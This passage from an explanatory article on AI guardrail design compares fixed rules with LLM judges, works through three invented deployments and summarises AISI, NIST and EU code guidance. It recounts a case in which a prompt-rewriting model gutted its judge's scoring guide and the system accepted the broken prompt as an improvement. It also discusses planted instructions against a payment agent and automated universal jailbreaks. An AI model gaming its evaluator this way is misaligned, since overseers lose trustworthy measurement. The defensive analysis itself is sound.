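In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reached a similar arrangement after running systems in which one language model rewrote prompts and another judged the results. In one early prototype, the first model replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving readable scores, so the software recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ones, so the system adopted the broken prompt as an improvement. In Wahi's later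 design, a fixed check's rejection stands even if the judge approves.

Wahi's systems improved prompts and didn't filter live traffic, so they are only indirect evidence about guardrails. The case for capping payments, as in the earlier refund example, doesn't depend on that evidence.

Wahi kept the language model for questions that no fixed rule can settle, and many guardrail decisions are of this kind. A rule that blocks the word "dose" would stop a question about plant fertilizer and miss "How many of these can I take?" Fixed rules also can't reliably tell whether a message is a threat or a joke, or whether a web page contains instructions aimed at the assistant. These questions need a trained classifier or an LLM judge, and the deployer has to accept some mistakes.

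A fixed rule is only as reliable as the data it uses. If an agent reads an invoice with new bank details, the rule should compare them with the company's own supplier records. A rule that takes the approved account number from the same email as the invoice would offer no protection, because a fraudster could have supplied both.

### Three deployments

The next table applies the method to three invented cases. The limits are examples, and a real deployer would derive its own.

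| | Public support chatbot | Agent that pays invoices | Protection against help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Offensive, wrong or off-topic replies | Payments to fraudsters | Detailed help with a weapon |
| Likely attacker | Curious customers with a few minutes | Fraudsters who send invoices and emails | Patient, skilled people with many accounts |
| Delay limit | 0.3 seconds for 99% of checks | A few seconds per payment | Low enough to stream replies |
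| False-positive limit | 0.05% for safety blocks | What staff can review | 0.05%, plus access for vetted researchers |
| No verdict in time | Switch to a backup, then fail open | Fail closed | Fail closed |
| Choice | Fast guard model or small judge with a list of permitted tasks | Fixed rules, then a slower judge | Cascade with a probe, plus account monitoring |

The support chatbot only answers questions and has no access to customer records, so most of its failures would be embarrassing rather than dangerous. Its guardrail mainly has to recognize which messages fit the chatbot's purpose. Pal and colleagues compared several ways of describing an assistant's purpose to a guardrail, using 2,180 mostly synthetic messages for four kinds of assistant. The guardrail caught 57% of off-topic messages when given only a general description, and 93.5% when given a list of permitted tasks that had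 been revised once after a review of its mistakes.

A list of forbidden requests caught only 14.5%, because nobody can list everything an assistant isn't for. Using both lists raised the false-positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2% and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The researchers also used the list of permitted tasks to label the messages, which probably favored that approach. Even so, the chatbot's owner should start with a list of permitted tasks.

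A false-positive rate of 3.6% would far exceed the chatbot's limit if each mistake led to a refusal. When the guardrail flags a message as off-topic, the chatbot can instead explain what it can help with, and refuse only requests that break a safety rule. A customer who asks about a delivery and gets a list of topics can try again, which is annoying but much less harmful than an accusation.

The payment agent can use a slower and much stricter guardrail than the chatbot can. A delay of three seconds doesn't matter for an invoice due next week, and a false alarm only sends the payment to a person for review. If the agent makes 400 payments a day and the guardrail flags 5% of the harmless ones, staff have about 20 extra payments to check. That is manageable here, though the same rate of false alarms would be intolerable in a chatbot.

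Fixed rules should come first. Suppose the agent can pay only suppliers already on file, up to $500 per payment and $5,000 a day. If planted instructions reach it 100 times a day and 5% of them succeed, the company could lose up to $2,500 a day. If they all succeeded, it would lose at most $5,000 a day, and the money would have gone to known suppliers who can return it. A judge can then look for problems that the rules miss, such as an order for 300 chairs from an office of ten people. The judge has to check each payment before the agent makes it, which a guardrail like Uber's doesn't do.

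Few companies have to build the third kind of protection themselves. A company that rents a model should first find out whether the developer's safeguards cover the version it is buying. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, points out that the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, and recommends assessing each major deployment separately.

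The model's developer shouldn't accept a guardrail that a skilled attacker can easily defeat, however much delay or memory it saves, so an average score isn't a useful criterion. Requiring zero successful attacks is unrealistic. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the AI Security Institute found some form of bypass for every system it had tested. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The developer should therefore set a minimum for the effort an attack requires, such as how long an expert team needs to find a universal jailbreak. It also needs monitoring and a plan for repairs.

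Strict guardrails make sense for weapons, but they also hinder legitimate science. GovAI recommends that developers report false-positive rates on harmless prompts and create trusted-access programs for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where they relax the model's restrictions. Trusted access lets a developer keep a low threshold for blocking public requests while still serving vetted vaccine laboratories. A cascade with an activation probe suits such a developer because it has enough traffic to make the savings worthwhile.

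### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on evaluating safeguards concerns this third kind of deployment. In the AI Security Institute's process, developers state the requirements and then list their safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the protection working over time. Next, they gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute accepts results on fixed datasets as one type of evidence, alongside attack tests. It also wants outside parties to gather or review the evidence.

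In its voluntary draft guidance, NIST asks for evidence that a safeguard works before anyone relies on it. It also advises developers to consider which other tools attackers already have, since blocking information that is easy to find elsewhere prevents little harm.

The EU code is more detailed. Its safety chapter calls for protections, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Developers must assess whether these protections work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. They must also leave a safety margin in case the protections fail. The code generally requires independent outside evaluators. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

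That chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Even those providers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

None of the three sets a pass mark for guardrails, such as a maximum attack success rate. Developers have to decide how much risk is acceptable and argue that their safeguards meet that standard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that results from large attack tests can be hard to connect to real decisions. It gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep risk below a stated level.

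Smaller deployers can borrow a principle from the EU code, under which a protection should be tested more thoroughly the more the decision to release a model depends on it. If the paying agent's fixed rules already limit losses to $5,000 a day, a few days of attack testing may be enough for its guardrail. If the guardrail is the only protection against fraud, the company should test it for much longer or add rules that limit losses.
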